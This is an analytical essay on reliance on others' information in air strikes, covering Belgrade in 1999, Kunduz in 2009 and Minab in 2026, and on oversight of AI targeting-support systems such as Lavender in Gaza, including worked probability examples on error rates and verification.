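It is unclear whether operators in war would do better or worse than these volunteers. Operators know their equipment and have more reason to be careful. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that people are less willing to accept AI recommendations when the stakes are high, partly because they worry about accountability. But soldiers may be exhausted or under fire, and their system may be right far more often than the random advisers in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

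An army could test its own operators by inserting wrong recommendations into realistic exercises, along with the evidence needed to reject them, and counting how many the operators accept. An operator who rejects 20 out of 20 has probably understood the evidence, but the army could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the operator accepts fewer than about 14 per cent of such errors. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, the operator would have to reject about 300 out of 300. Operators who know that the exercise contains planted errors may also be more suspicious than they would be during routine wartime duty.

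## Relying on other people's information: the Belgrade embassy in 1999 and Kunduz in 2009

An exercise with planted errors can test whether operators use the evidence on their own screens. In many air strikes, however, the mistake is in information someone else recorded days or years earlier, and the crew dropping the bomb have no evidence against it. Horowitz and Scharre let a pilot rely on other people's information but ruled out "blind trust", without explaining how to distinguish acceptable reliance from blind trust. Officials and judges had to consider who could rely on whom after two crewed air strikes, on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009.

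### How the CIA found the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

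American intelligence officers knew the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but bombing it required coordinates. In mid-April, an officer tried to work them out from two commercial maps, printed in 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate. The 1997 map showed the embassy in the old part of the city, which it had left in 1996, and an unidentified building at its new site. American diplomats later told the Chinese government this, and the Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015) reproduces their explanation.

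The officer used "intersection" and "resection", techniques that soldiers learn for estimating the position of a distant point from known points. Tenet said these give only an approximate location and that nobody should use them to aim bombs. The techniques led the officer to the embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

Several groups of people then reviewed the target, but none of their checks could easily have exposed the mistake.

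| Check | What the reviewers looked at | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The proposal to attack the directorate | Nobody described or questioned the method of locating it |
| Search for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby | Several American databases | All those that listed the embassy had it at its old address, some four miles away |
| Satellite images | The building and its surroundings | No flag, seal or other marking identified an embassy |
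| Reviews at US European Command and the Joint Staff | Whether the coordinates matched the target database | An analyst had entered the same coordinates in the database |

Tenet called the last of these checks circular. It could have caught a typing error, but not a building that the first officer had misidentified. The CIA had also sent the proposal without any warning that the location was uncertain, so the military reviewers assumed it was accurate.

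A simple calculation shows why more reviewers would have helped so little. Suppose a building has been targeted by mistake, and all the reviewers rely on the same database. With probability *d*, the database is wrong about the building and they all miss the error. If the database is right, each of *n* reviewers still misses the error with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*ⁿ. With *d* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.2, three reviewers all miss it about 5.8 per cent of the time, and ten about 5.0 per cent. But if the three reviewers also telephone someone who knows the city, and that person has an even chance of spotting the error, the chance that everyone misses it falls to about 2.9 per cent.

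Tenet acknowledged that some American officials had visited the new embassy and that a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, which nobody had copied into the databases. He argued that no agency can keep databases current for every city in the world, and that these databases were meant to catalogue targets, not places to avoid. That is a fair defence of gaps in a worldwide database, but a weaker defence of a review of a single building in a city that NATO had been bombing for weeks. Tenet also said the reviewers should have consulted the people who knew where the embassy was.

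### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer did suspect a mistake. He had learned of the proposal by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block from the marked building. On 4 May, he telephoned an officer at the military headquarters in Naples who was responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for a training course.

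When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He called Naples again but could not reach the same person, and somebody else told him that the aircraft was already on its way. According to CIA investigators, people in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. No senior manager who might have stopped the strike heard about the problem.

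The officer knew that the description and the location did not match. That should have been enough to delay an attack on a fixed office building, even though he did not know it was an embassy. His warning failed partly because he had no recognised way to put a target on hold. He had to persuade a stranger by telephone, and the stranger apparently had no duty to stop and find out exactly what the officer meant.

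### The committee's view of the aircrew and senior leaders

The prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee to review complaints about NATO's campaign. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee concluded that the embassy was clearly a civilian object. It considered that the aircrew should bear no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It recommended that the prosecutor not investigate the bombing.

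The conclusion about the aircrew is persuasive. They had coordinates for a building in a dark city, and the building stood where their instructions placed it. Unlike a pilot who sees children in the yard, they apparently had nothing that contradicted what they had been told. The conclusion about the leaders is harder to assess, because the committee did not explain what the leaders should have done to make sure the other agency's information was sound.

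The ICTY committee said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, but that a few failures do not prove the system inadequate if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. NATO had flown thousands of sorties with few such errors. But the Belgrade target had not come through the usual system. It was the only one the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), and the agency had no written procedure for the officers who prepared it. The good record of the military's targeting staff was therefore weak evidence that this proposal was reliable.

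The committee advised on whether to open a criminal investigation. It did not decide whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target, or whether the officers who had located the building were liable. In June 2000, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, announced that she would not investigate any part of the campaign (ICTY, *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign*, 2000). By then, the CIA had dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six managers.

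All of this assumes that the bombing was an accident, which the Chinese government did not accept. According to the American media-criticism group FAIR, the London *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* quoted NATO sources who said the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. If they were right, the bombing did not result from mistaken reliance on other people's information. But Tenet's account is detailed and embarrassing to his own agency, and no public evidence has refuted it.

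### What Colonel Klein had at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the insurgents got people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, the base's commander, ordered American aircraft to bomb the tankers that night. The European Court of Human Rights reconstructed what he knew in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), which calls him "Colonel K."

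Klein's most important source was an Afghan informant, who spoke to an interpreter by telephone. A German captain took Klein's questions to the interpreter and brought back the informant's replies. The captain arranged at least seven calls, and the informant repeatedly said that only insurgents were at the sandbank. Klein had worked with the informant a few days earlier and found his information reliable.

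Klein also had video. At about 12:15 a.m., a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent pictures showing them, several other vehicles and many people. The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12:48. NATO headquarters told Klein's staff that he could have a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. He declared that they were, although no troops were there, and two American F-15s arrived at about 1:10.

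The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. Klein refused, but he took other steps to limit the damage. He chose 500-pound bombs instead of the heavier ones the pilots recommended, with delayed fuses to reduce their effect. The bombs fell at 1:49. The dead included Abdul Bayan, twelve, and Nesarullah, eight. Their father, Abdul Hanan, later took the case to the European court.

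Germany's Federal Prosecutor General treated the match between the informant's description and the video as a reason to believe the informant. The match was good evidence that he knew what was happening at the river, but much weaker evidence on the most important question, whether civilians were present. The prosecutor accepted that the Taliban dressed like civilians, so the video would have looked much the same with or without villagers in it.

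The seven calls all relied on the same informant. They could show whether the situation had changed, but if he was lying, or counted villagers who helped the Taliban as insurgents, he would probably give the same answer each time. Hanan claimed in the German courts that the informant had not been at the sandbank. The court of appeal found that Hanan had not offered suitable evidence for this.

Other facts also made it seem unlikely that civilians were present. It was nearly two in the morning, insurgents dominated the area, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. But it was also Ramadan, and Hanan says many people were outside at night. Free fuel might also attract people from a poor village. The informant had reported that the insurgents were emptying the tankers. Klein could have asked who was carrying the fuel away, though we cannot know what answer he would have received.

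In some respects, Klein was well placed to meet ICRAC's conditions. He had a nearly current picture of the target area, about 40 minutes to deliberate after the F-15s arrived, and the ability to call off the attack until the bombs fell. But he did not know the most important fact, that many of the people near the tankers were civilians. Better pictures from the same height would probably not have shown this. The low pass might have made it matter less by driving people away.

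### How many people died

Nobody has established the death toll. A German team reached the sandbank nearly eleven hours after the strike and found a few destroyed cars and no bodies. The prosecutor said local customs ruled out exhumations and DNA tests. He estimated that about 50 people had been killed or injured, significantly more of them Taliban than civilians.

Germany later paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 people who died and to 11 injured people, without accepting legal liability. Hanan's lawyer was authorised to represent relatives of another 113 people said to have died. Press reports of NATO's inquiry put the toll as high as 142. Chantal Meloni, who advised Hanan, wrote in Just Security that around a hundred civilians were killed and injured.

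These figures are not directly comparable, because some include the injured and the payments may have covered fighters' families. The prosecutor thought the number could not show what Klein had expected, and he was right that a high toll does not prove a commander foresaw it. But if most of the dead were villagers, the informant's repeated assurance was badly wrong, which makes how Klein checked it more important.

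### What the German authorities decided

In April 2010, the Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation of Klein and the sergeant who had assisted him. He considered two kinds of offence separately. One was the German war crime of causing disproportionate civilian harm, which requires the attacker to expect that harm with certainty. The prosecutor believed Klein's account that he had expected no civilian casualties, which ruled out this crime whether or not Klein had good grounds for expecting none.

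For murder and other ordinary crimes, the prosecutor relied on the lawfulness of the strike under the law of war, which required him to consider what Klein had reason to believe. He concluded that Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were present, and that no further reconnaissance was possible in time. He also thought that a warning could have defeated the legitimate aim of killing the fighters. He considered breaches of NATO's rules of engagement irrelevant because those rules protected civilians more than the law required.

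The claim about time is open to doubt. The tankers had been stuck for hours and the F-15s were overhead. Waiting was risky, because Klein feared that the Taliban would recover the tankers or the fuel, and he had been warned of a planned vehicle bombing against his base. But the prosecutor's published reasoning, as the European Court of Human Rights summarises it, does not show that the tankers were about to move. The false report of troops in contact also matters more than the prosecutor allowed. NATO's condition limited when a commander could call in aircraft. Klein declared a contact that did not exist, so the pilots, who relied on him as he relied on the informant, had false information about the urgency of the attack.

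The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. This was an alternative argument, and none of the court decisions that followed adopted it as the law on proportionality.

Hanan asked the Düsseldorf Court of Appeal to order a prosecution, but in 2011 it dismissed his motion as inadmissible because he had not dealt with enough of the evidence. In 2015, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the investigation had been effective and that the prosecutor's view of Klein's beliefs was not arbitrary. This was limited approval, because the prosecutor's view could be wrong without being arbitrary.

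Hanan and an Afghan widow also sued Germany for compensation. On 6 October 2016, the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, dismissed the claims. It held that the German law on state liability for officials' misconduct does not cover harm to foreigners in combat missions abroad. It also held that Klein had not culpably breached his duties in any case, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present. In 2020, the Constitutional Court refused to take up a complaint against this judgment. It expressed doubt about the blanket exclusion of combat missions but left the finding on Klein's conduct in place.

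The civil judgment therefore supports Klein's reliance on the informant more strongly than the criminal decisions do, because an unreasonable mistake could have been a breach of duty even without criminal intent. But the judges found only that Klein was not at fault given the means he had that night, and did not decide that a single informant is always enough.

### What the European court decided

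In February 2021, the Grand Chamber held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). Hanan had complained about the investigation, not the bombing itself, so the judges had to decide whether the European Convention on Human Rights required Germany to investigate and whether it had done so adequately.

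The judges found that Germany had to investigate the strike because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops, the law of war and German law required an investigation, and Afghan authorities could not legally conduct one. They also considered the investigation adequate, because the German authorities had established the facts thoroughly and reliably enough to determine whether the use of force was lawful. They did not themselves decide whether Klein had taken all feasible precautions or whether the strike was lawful.

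The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, the Berlin organisation that backed Hanan's case, was disappointed by the outcome but valued the duty to investigate and called the ruling significant for military operations abroad (ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021)). Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) describes the finding that Germany had fulfilled this duty as unconvincing. The investigation had weaknesses. Klein took part in some of the early interviews, and the prosecutor closed the case without hearing Hanan. The Constitutional Court had thought that more witnesses from the riverbank would not have changed the result, since they could not testify to what Klein knew. That is right about his intent, but they might have helped to show whether the informant was there and how obvious it was that villagers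 were present.

### When a mistaken belief excuses

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation, such as believing that an embassy is an arms agency. Someone who knows that a building is an embassy but believes the law allows attacks on embassies makes a mistake of law, which rarely excuses them. Whether a mistake of fact excuses someone depends on what they are accused of.

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. If the crime requires an intention to attack civilians, a commander who honestly believed that everyone at the river was a fighter did not commit it. The belief need not be reasonable, but judges are less likely to accept that a commander honestly held an absurd one.

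An honest but mistaken belief is a weaker defence where the crime requires only recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case. Suppose a commander thinks a building is probably a barracks, knows there is a serious risk that it is a school, and attacks without checking. If it is a school, the commander was mistaken, but the attack was still reckless because the commander knew of the risk.

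An attacker whose mistake rules out a crime can still breach the duty to take feasible precautions, unless the belief was reasonable and the attacker had done what was practicable to check it. Several people's mistakes can also add up to a violation even if none of them is personally guilty. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and their car contained no bomb. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, what their superiors had told them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not sufficiently allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. This was a peacetime police operation, where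 the rules on force are stricter than in war, but the division of responsibility would suit the Belgrade case well, because clearing the person who acted on wrong information does not clear the people who presented a guess as a fact.

### Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, and Iranian state media at least 182. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters reported in March that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Two of Reuters' sources said that targeting staff appeared to have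 used out-of-date intelligence (The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*).

The explanation for the error still comes mainly from unnamed officials. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Similarly, the correct address of the Chinese embassy was in a report that nobody used to update the database.

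The officials also described pressure to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. The command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Some staff apparently expected their targeting software to flag outdated records.

CNN's account, summarised in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, is more damaging. Three sources said that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. If so, Minab differs from Belgrade in an important way, because the commanders in 2026 had a warning that their data might be wrong, while the reviewers in 1999 did not know that their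 data on the embassy were wrong.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It concluded that the United States had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also said the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaked accounts of the Pentagon inquiry do not mention this intelligence, but both versions could be true, since planners might have had an old classification and a new report.

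The evidence is strong that an American strike hit a working school and that old data contributed. It does not yet establish who knew about the warnings. The Pentagon's findings could help to settle this, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections at the earliest.

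### Conditions for reasonable reliance

The following four conditions for when an attacker may rely on other people's information are inferred from what went wrong in these cases. No court or committee in these cases listed such conditions, and the four are stricter than what the German authorities required of Klein.

A source should be competent on the particular point he is reporting. The officer who located the directorate knew how to navigate on land, but that did not qualify him to choose a building for a bomber to strike. Klein's informant may have been able to report accurately that two tankers were stuck, but he may not have been able to tell which of the people around them in the dark were insurgents, or willing to say so if he could. A few accurate reports on other matters are some evidence that a source is honest, but little evidence that he can identify insurgents.

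Somebody should also check the information against a source that would not share its errors. Reviewing the same database or calling the same informant again is not enough. In Belgrade, an independent check might have been a conversation with a diplomat who had visited the embassy. At Kunduz, it might have been another informant or a patrol, although a patrol would have risked an ambush. An attacker who cannot get such a check may still have to act, but should then treat the information as uncertain and choose a method that does less harm if the information is wrong, as the pilots' low pass would have done at Kunduz.

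The attacker should know how old the information is, counting from when somebody last looked at the place rather than when somebody last copied the record. Even a slow rate of change matters across a long target list. If one military site in 200 changes to civilian use each year, about five of 1,000 sites will have changed after one year and about 49 after ten. Klein's information was recent, at most minutes or hours old. At Minab, images that could have corrected the record had existed for almost a decade.

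Finally, anyone who notices that something does not fit should ask about it, and the attack should wait for the answer if it safely can. The officer who had doubts in the Belgrade case tried to ask. His experience suggests that the person who receives the question must share this duty, or a warning can reach the right headquarters without stopping the attack. At Minab, a mark that a record needed review amounted to such a question, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders proceeded without an answer.

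People can meet these conditions without repeating everyone else's work, which a commander could object is impossible in war. Tenet concluded that people who nominate a target should state how confident they are in its location and what evidence they have for it, which takes only a few lines. A pilot who reads "position estimated from street addresses, not confirmed" can ask for confirmation without knowing anything about the maps.

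The objection is stronger when there is little time. But the embassy and the school were fixed buildings that planners had selected before the attack, and the tankers were stuck. The officer who plans to send an aircraft over ten kilometres of road is in a similar position before launch. If the brigade's intelligence section reports that no ambulances use the road, the officer can ask who watched it, on which day, and whether anyone has spoken to the village hospital.

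## Relying on a machine's recommendation: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

An officer who approves strikes on people picked out by software may have nobody to ask about the source of the information, whereas the officer who plans to attack the road can ask the intelligence section who watched it and on which day. The Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza that raise this problem, Lavender and the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew). Both are reported to be decision-support systems. People approve the strikes, so the systems are not autonomous weapons, but they matter here because the approving officer's knowledge of the target comes largely from software.

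The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. The Gospel became widely known in November 2023 through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation of the bombing of Gaza. Such software can propose targets quickly. According to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military had gone from 50 proposed targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a single day in May 2021.

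### What six intelligence officers described

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published a report on the AI system Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the report. The officers said that Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same features in everybody else. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target.

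The report does not list all of these features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system and gives examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses.

At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 per cent of the population, though this is not the number the military attacked. A senior officer, called B. in the report, said the total kept changing with the threshold. His superiors demanded more targets, and on days when no targets remained above the usual score, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

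According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The military then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For supposed junior members, the only remaining check on the person was whether he was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

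Other software alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there at night with his family. Two officers said that in the first weeks the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member it targeted.

The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending around the time that, according to others, the military first allowed officers to adopt the lists automatically, so it is unclear how many people died because of the loosest procedure. But the officers had direct experience of the work, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves.

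### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) denies that either system selects targets by itself, and denies using them to break international law. Its explanation, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being included in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the sources independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says the commander must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike and may not rely on a figure for a whole category of targets.

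In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave in Tel Aviv in 2023. In footage that +972 and Local Call obtained, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked the results and set a threshold. He may have been talking about a different system, and he emphasised that people make the final decisions.

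The military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. The rules could have required an independent examination even if people did not carry one out. But the military's claim that commanders assessed civilian harm separately for each strike contradicts the officers' claim that commanders applied a fixed allowance to all junior members.

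*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems, though the evidence suggests that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Legal researchers have mostly asked what would follow if the officers were telling the truth. Emelie Andersin of Leiden University argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a 20-second check of a target's sex can never satisfy the rule of distinction. She also writes that the officers' statements suggest staff knew civilian men were on the lists and accepted the risk. If so, the mistakes differ from that of the aircrew in Belgrade, who were excused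 because they had no reason to suspect anything.

### Why an accurate system can produce a bad list

Suppose software examines 10,000 people in a district, of whom 200 are fighters and the rest civilians. It finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. It therefore lists 180 fighters and 196 civilians, so a person on the list is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

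The software has classified 9,784 of the 10,000 people correctly, and its makers could truthfully call it about 98 per cent accurate. But nearly all of those 9,784 are civilians it left off the list, so the approver can learn little from the figure about the person named. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 9,800 people correctly and score slightly higher.

Lowering the threshold flags more of the fighters, but the number of civilians flagged rises much faster. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the figures in all three rows are invented.

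| Threshold | Fighters listed (of 200) | Civilians listed (of 9,800) | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| Middle | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| Low | 194 | 784 | 20% |

An officer who approves names at the low threshold because the list has run short may see exactly the same screen as before, even though four in five of the people listed are now civilians. The share of civilians also depends on who is in the district. If all but 20 of the fighters leave, the same software at the middle threshold lists 18 fighters and about 200 civilians.

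The 90 per cent that the officers reported for Lavender is the share of people on the list whom the checkers judged to belong there, so it already reflects how rare militants are in the population. The comparable figure in the example is 48 per cent. If the 90 per cent held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

A random sample of 300 names would put the true accuracy rate between roughly 87 and 93 per cent, so chance matters less than two other limits on the result. It applies only to the threshold at which staff drew the sample, which B. said later fell, and it depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition,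 they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

In June 2026, Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender based partly on journalists' investigations. In the later *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Rehak says that Lavender uses "positive-unlabeled learning", in which engineers have confirmed examples of the people they are looking for but none of anybody else. The rest of the population is unlabelled. The training data alone therefore cannot show how often the software flags civilians, because an unlabelled person it flags might be a civilian or a militant nobody knew about. To find out, somebody has to investigate a sample of the flagged people using other evidence.

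One of the officers said the protocol was that even if you were not sure the machine was right, "you know that statistically it's fine". The law of war requires an attacker to treat each person as a civilian in case of doubt. An approver who knows only that one name in ten is wrong has the same reason to doubt every name, even though the error rate may be a reasonable way to judge the list as a whole. Even on a narrow reading of the rule, it is hard to justify leaving a doubt unresolved when the approver has not looked at the available evidence. Approving names because most of the list is right also comes close to treating the whole list as one attack, which stretches the concept of an attack in the way Moyes feared.

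### What the approver would need to see

In 2013, Article 36 asked that people planning an attack know why a specific object had come up as a target. By the officers' account, B. knew almost nothing about why, only that a score was high enough and that the voice was a man's. If half of the 196 civilians in the example are women, his check would remove those 98 and leave 180 fighters and 98 civilian men, with no way for him to tell the two groups apart.

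The Israeli military's published rules would come much closer to satisfying Article 36's original demand. They require the analyst to examine the basis of each suggestion from the Gospel using the underlying sources. If the target were a person, the analyst would have to see the evidence itself, for example that he joined a certain WhatsApp group in March and has changed his phone three times since.

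The approver also needs to know how common the same pattern is among civilians. Suppose that 60 per cent of fighters change their phones often, but only 5 per cent of civilians do. Among the 10,000 people, 120 fighters and 490 civilians would fit the pattern, so about one in five of them would be a fighter. Suppose war then begins, and the share of civilians who fit the pattern rises to 30 per cent as people flee, lose their phones or lend them to relatives. Now 2,940 civilians fit it, and only about one in 25 of the people who fit it is a fighter. Frequent phone changes, already weak evidence that someone is a fighter, have become almost worthless. An approver who sees only a score of 85 cannot tell whether the software accounts for this change.

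A score can also mislead because people may read 85 as an 85 per cent chance that someone is a fighter. That reading is justified only if somebody has checked that about 85 in every 100 people with that score are fighters. Otherwise the score may rank people sensibly without measuring how likely any of them is to be a fighter. Andersin also warns of anchoring, in which a commander starts from a misleadingly high score and adjusts too little for contrary evidence.

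An error rate is most useful when it covers cases like the one under review. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. An average error rate of 10 per cent could combine a rate of 2 per cent for people whom two informants had also named with a rate of 40 per cent for people linked to Hamas only by a phone. If the screen showed which group a person belonged to, the approver would know which cases needed more time.

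The age of the data matters because an attack on a person at home depends on three facts. The person must be a fighter, the phone must still be his, and he must be in the house when the bomb falls. If each of these is 90 per cent certain and the mistakes are independent, all three are true only 73 per cent of the time. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The officers also said that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was away, because nobody had checked in real time, and that software miscounted the civilians in each household. The approver should see when somebody last confirmed each of the three facts.

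Andersin points out that facial recognition can identify a person but cannot assess whether the law protects him, for example because he has surrendered or is wounded. Even when the identification is correct, an approver also needs recent information about what the person is doing.

### Questioning an analyst and questioning a model

Without such software, an officer relies on an analyst who says that a man is a fighter. The officer can ask how the analyst knows, who saw the man, and whether that person might have mistaken his brother for him. The analyst may remember something that never went into the file, or admit to being unsure. If the questions reveal a gap, the analyst can call the source.

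A model can display the data that raised a person's score, if its designers allowed for this, but it has no information beyond the data people supplied. Some systems now appear easier to question. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that users of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and battle-management system, can question it in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude. This may help an officer find a record quickly. But a language model can give a convincing explanation that does not describe how another program calculated its score, so the officer still needs to open the record.

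An analyst can be fired for a careless identification, as a CIA officer was after the Belgrade bombing. As the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* argues, combatants cannot transfer their legal responsibility to software. The people who chose the training data, set the threshold, approved the system or accepted its output must therefore answer for a model's mistake.

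The officer who approves a strike may not know who made the earlier decisions that led to it, or what those decisions were. One officer in Gaza said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. An approver who received an alert about one of those people would have seen a name and an address, but nothing to show that the person had been added because one officer wanted more targets.

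Checking a case a second time is also less likely to catch a model's mistake than an analyst's, even if both get 10 per cent of cases wrong. Analysts who make mistakes for different reasons will often catch each other's, but running the same model again gives the same answers. The model's mistakes may also fall on the same kinds of people, such as rescue workers whose phone records resemble those of militants.

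Analysts' errors can coincide as well, especially if they share a database or have all been told to expect enemies in a particular street. B. gave another reason to prefer the machine: everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because a grieving analyst may judge people guilty too readily. But the software did not remove those emotions from the decision, because people who felt them, and who were under pressure to attack more, still chose the threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill.

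Testers can run a model on thousands of past cases and measure its mistakes, which armies rarely do with their analysts. A commander could therefore have better grounds for relying on a well-tested model than on an analyst with a good reputation. The 90 per cent figure from Gaza came from a test of this kind. According to the officers, the military used the result to justify no longer checking individual names, when it could have kept testing as the threshold and the population changed.

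### Whether software can improve verification

The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help people comply with the law by gathering and analysing more information in less time. The Israeli military likewise says that its tools give analysts the latest relevant sources and reduce mistakes. In the case of the Minab school, for example, a program that compared a list of targets with recent satellite images might have detected the football pitch, and one that searched several databases might have found the analyst's note from 2019.

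Software of this kind helps users find reasons not to attack. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces currently use targeting systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value military targets as possible. The same technology could serve either purpose, so its effect on civilians depends partly on which one commanders choose.

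How much verification helps also depends on whether the analyst has independent evidence. Suppose an analyst reviews every name on the list of 180 fighters and 196 civilians, using sources that the software did not have. If the analyst confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the civilians, 162 fighters and about 20 civilians remain, so 89 per cent of the people on the shorter list are fighters. If the analyst instead reviews every name using the same phone data as the software, and therefore still confirms 90 per cent of the fighters but wrongly confirms 70 per cent of the civilians, about 137 civilians remain and the share of fighters is only 54 per cent.

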